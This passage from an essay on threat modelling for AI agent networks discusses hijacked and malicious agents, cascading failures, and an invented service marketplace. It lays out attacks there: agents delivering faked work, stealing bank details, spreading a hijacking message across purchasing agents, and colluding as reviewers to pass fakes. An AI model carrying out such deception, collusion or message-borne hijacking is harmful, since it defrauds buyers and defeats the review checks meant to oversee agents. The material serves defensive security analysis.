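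A hijacked agent may also start with a good reputation and access to its owner's files, while a newly registered malicious agent has to earn both.

One threat model is enough for both hijacked and deliberately malicious agents when testing whether a victim recognises or resists a message. The model should treat the two separately once a defence depends on an owner's response, a deposit, a reputation or a repair. The test for hijacked agents should measure how long the owner takes to remove every copy of the attack, and the test for malicious agents should measure how soon the attacker can return and how much returning costs.

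### How severe a harm to include

A threat model could stop at the theft of $40 or extend to the collapse of a market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) takes the broad view. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and discusses seven factors that make failure more likely, including network effects, unstable dynamics and weak security. A threat model that counted only stolen payments would miss the harm in one of the paper's case studies, where collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market would slightly raise prices for very many drivers.

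One reason to include cascades in the threat model is that agents resemble and depend on each other. If thousands of them run on the same model, one message might mislead them all within minutes. Schroeder de Witt uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a case study adapted from Hammond and colleagues, to show how fast automated systems can react. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period the day before. He suggests that AI agents would be able to exploit such a crash more flexibly, or might even cause one deliberately.

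The example is also the best evidence for sceptics. Schroeder de Witt notes that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day. There is even less evidence about AI agents, and Baek and colleagues found few tests of harm to whole systems. Even the attack on Hugging Face led to stolen files, not a wider collapse. Thieves also have a reason to avoid a catastrophe, because they need a working market to steal from.

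Sceptics can add that a catastrophe requires four conditions to be met together. The attack must reach many agents and work on most of them, those agents must control something important, and the attack must continue until it is too late to stop. If each condition had a 10% chance and they were independent, all four would be met in an average of one in 10,000 attempts.

But the other side disputes that the conditions are independent. Suppose the agents share a model, so that once an attack reaches many of them, each remaining condition has a 50% chance. The probability that all four conditions hold is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 80. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak reassurance if companies are about to give agents more authority over money and machines.

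Given these doubts, a threat model shouldn't assume that markets or infrastructure will collapse just because agents can influence each other. It should still include cascades inside the network, which researchers have produced in laboratories and can measure. A sensible limit is to include any harm for which the writer can describe every step and test at least some of them. Agents that control a power grid or a large share of a market need a separate model that includes the grid's or market's own safeguards.

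### An invented marketplace

The following marketplace and its numbers are invented. A thousand small firms each have a purchasing agent that buys one $40 service a week, such as bookkeeping or translation. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the agents buy 50,000 services for $2 million. The sellers are service agents whose owners nobody has checked.

The marketplace holds each payment in escrow. When a seller delivers, the marketplace picks three reviewers at random from 200 other service agents and pays the seller if at least two approve the work. The seller pays a $2 review fee for each job, whatever the verdict.

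| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | The buyers' money, the documents they send and the correctness of the work |
| System boundary | The directory, purchasing agents, service agents, escrow, reviews and the messages between them |
| Origin | An operator builds the agent to cheat, by instruction or training |
| Goal | To make as much money as possible within three months |
| Knowledge | All the rules, the jobs it receives and the verdicts on its own work, but not the names of its reviewers |
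| Permitted actions | Registering, taking jobs, delivering any text and writing to buyers, but not forging signatures or breaking into servers |
| Number and coordination | One service agent with no allies |
| Ability to adapt | It may revise its methods after every verdict and retrain its model |
| Budget | $5,000 and 1,000 jobs |
| Left out | Dishonest buyers and marketplace staff, service agents hijacked by outsiders, and losses outside the marketplace |

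Three attacks seem most important. The losses below are what the marketplace would expect without any defence.

| Attack | Likelihood | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering made-up work | 1,000 times a year | $40 | $40,000 |
| Copying bank details to send false invoices | 20 times a year | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Hijacking purchasing agents with a message that spreads | Once in ten years | $800,000 | $80,000 |

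Made-up work is the most likely attack, and the spreading message causes the largest average loss. But the ranking by average loss depends on how often the message succeeds, which is the hardest number to estimate. If it succeeded once in 50 years instead of once in ten, its average loss would fall to $16,000 and it would rank last. The marketplace should therefore consider likelihood and loss separately, not just their product.

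Each attack needs its own security claim. For made-up work, the marketplace could claim that the attacker in the table gets paid for fewer than 5% of its fakes. Cheating breaks even at 5%, because the average payment per fake (5% of $40) then equals the $2 review fee.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves one fake in ten, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of three approve is

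3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The attacker earns an average of $1.12 per fake and pays $2, so it loses an average of 88 cents on each one. The marketplace could test the claim by hiring a red team to deliver 1,000 fakes. If 28 got through, the true rate would probably be below about 4%, which would support the claim. A test of 100 fakes would be too small, because if three got through, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%. The marketplace should also check the last few hundred fakes separately, since an attacker that learns from the verdicts may improve.

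### How collusion changes the claim

Now suppose the attacker may own some of the 200 reviewers. Those reviewers always approve its fakes, and the others are as accurate as before.

| Reviewers the attacker owns | Fakes that get paid | Average profit per fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | −$0.88 |
| 8 | 5.0% | About zero |
| 20 | 9.4% | $1.76 |
| 60 | 31% | $10.35 |

The original claim fails once the attacker owns eight reviewers, or 4% of the total. This threshold is far below the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement because honest reviewers also make mistakes and the attacker needs only occasional success to profit. A test that followed the original threat model exactly would not reveal the problem.

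Honest reviewers could cause similar damage if they all ran on the same model. In the extreme case, they would all make the same mistakes, and 10% of fakes would get through without any collusion. The entry on number and coordination should therefore cover the defenders as well as the attacker.

The marketplace could instead claim that fewer than 5% of fakes get paid as long as the attacker owns at most seven of the 200 reviewers and the honest reviewers' mistakes are independent. This claim is still testable, but it provides very little assurance where registration is free, because the attacker can add an eighth reviewer for nothing. To make the claim useful, the marketplace would have to verify who owns each reviewer or hire reviewers from outside.
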